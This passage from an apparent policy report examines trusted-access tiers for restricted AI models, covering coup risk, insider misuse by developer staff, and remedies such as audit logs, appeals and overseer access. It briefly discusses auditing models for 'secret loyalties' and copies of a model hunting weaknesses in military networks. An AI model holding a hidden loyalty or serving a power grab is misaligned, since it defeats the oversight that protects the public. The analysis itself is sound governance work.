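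Trusted-access tiers are mainly relevant to the last of these. Someone who controls such a model could run a huge number of copies at once, and have them look for weaknesses in military networks and plan each step. Their opponents might have nothing comparable and might not know the model exists. Davidson and colleagues think the danger grows if AI takes over AI research, because the leading project could then pull further ahead.

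No public evidence suggests that anyone has attempted a coup with a restricted model. Today's tiers also give customers relatively little of what a coup would need. Mythos and Fable share the same underlying model, and approved Mythos users face fewer restrictions on hacking but get no better help with strategy or persuasion than Fable users. Hacking tools can disable a ministry's computers, but coup plotters would still need another way to make the army obey them.

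The developer's own staff can use a new model before any customer, in every subject, and some of them can use it without the safeguards. Programs that vet customers don't cover them. Employers check the people they hire, but Peter Williams's employer promoted him while he was stealing its software exploits. A chief executive is even harder to supervise, because the people who would have to report misuse work for that executive.

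Davidson and colleagues therefore aim their proposed safeguards mostly at developers and governments. They say developers should write rules against using AI for a coup, enforce them on their own leaders, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that AI with the same secret loyalty can't control all of those systems.

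Tiers provide some of that sharing, since hundreds of outside organizations can see what a model does and use it to defend themselves. They provide less when they open months after the developer's staff began using the model. The proposal to make models refuse also has a legal problem in the United States. When a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, the company's power to shape how a model behaves counted against it.

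### Where the defenses of restricted access hold

Developers' most obvious defense of restricted access is that general release would also arm attackers. This is a strong reason not to give everyone a model that writes exploits on request. It is a much weaker reason to give the model to 50 organizations instead of 5,000, or to keep their names secret. The defense also depends on approved users being less dangerous than the public. That is probably true of most companies, but less clearly true of an intelligence agency or a developer's own leaders, who already have more power.

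Exclusive access to any given model is also temporary, because open-weight models catch up within months. But developers release new restricted models every few months, and the same customers usually move up to them. If the gap stays constant, customers with the newest model can always handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as anyone can with a downloaded model. Some uses also require only a brief advantage. For example, a coup only has to succeed once, and a spy agency that gets into a network in May can still be there in December.

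OpenAI's reply is to spread access more widely. In a statement to Nextgov/FCW for *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), it contrasted its approach with restricting advanced cyber capabilities to "a very small group of approved partners". Wide tiers with published criteria answer much of the criticism that developers act as kingmakers, and they let more countries in. They help least in the top tier, where OpenAI also picks its first customers. Wider access also means more people could leak it, so a developer can't widen its most dangerous tier indefinitely. However many customers a developer admits, its own staff get the next model before they do.

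Many people benefit from restricted models without ever using one. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. Help Net Security reports that the teams found and fixed flaws while the water systems kept running, which protected every household they serve. Firefox users likewise get Mozilla's repairs automatically. These shared benefits are probably the best reason to accept some inequality in access. That reason doesn't apply to software that no approved organization maintains, such as a program written for a few clinics, or to flaws that the finder keeps secret. The people who benefit also have no say in which systems are secured first.

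### Remedies compared

None of the usual remedies addresses all three worries equally well.

| Remedy | Position in early December 2026 | Helps most with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criteria | Developers publish many of theirs, the US government does not | Favoritism between companies | The top tiers still require judgment |
| Appeals | Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply | Mistaken refusals | A slow appeal can outlast the head start |
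| Lists of members | Partial | Favoritism between companies and countries | Thieves learn whom to target |
| Logs open to auditors | Developers keep logs but generally control who sees them | Misuse by governments and staff | Logs may reveal clients' weaknesses or state secrets |
| Expiry dates for exclusivity | None announced | Lasting commercial and national advantages | The date may arrive before the safeguards are ready |
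| Access for oversight bodies | Some have it, at times to older versions | Misuse by governments and developers | Overseers may answer to the government they oversee |

Developers could fully adopt public criteria and appeals now, with little effort. But these measures would not prevent a spy agency that meets every criterion from getting access.

Lists of members would reveal more. As of April, Anthropic had publicly named only 12 of the roughly 40 organizations counted in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), and the NSA was reportedly among the unnamed organizations. Some members, such as small water utilities, have fair reasons to avoid attention. A developer could publish the number of approved users by country and type, including government agencies, and give the full list to a legislative committee in confidence.

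Expiry dates would work best if they ended a tier's exclusivity but kept its vetting. For instance, a developer could have six months after launch to open a cyber tier to every applicant who meets its published criteria, or explain publicly why it needs longer. By then, attackers will often have a downloadable model that is nearly as good, so admitting more defenders adds only modest risk. There is no comparable estimate of when open models catch up in biology, so a fixed date there would be much harder to justify.

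Auditors who read logs are the most direct check on abuse by insiders, provided the logs also cover the developer's employees and executives. Anthropic might be unable to supply logs of the NSA's use. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, and a classified network is likely to raise the same problem. The agency itself would then have to give the records to people with security clearance, such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees.

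Those overseers need access to the models too. If a developer gives an oversight body an older version than its most privileged customers have, the body can't judge what those customers can do. ENISA was in that position in September. Overseers also need technical staff. Warner, who sits on the committee that supervises the NSA, heard about Mythos from the agency's director but, according to the official who corrected him, mistook a security test for something worse.
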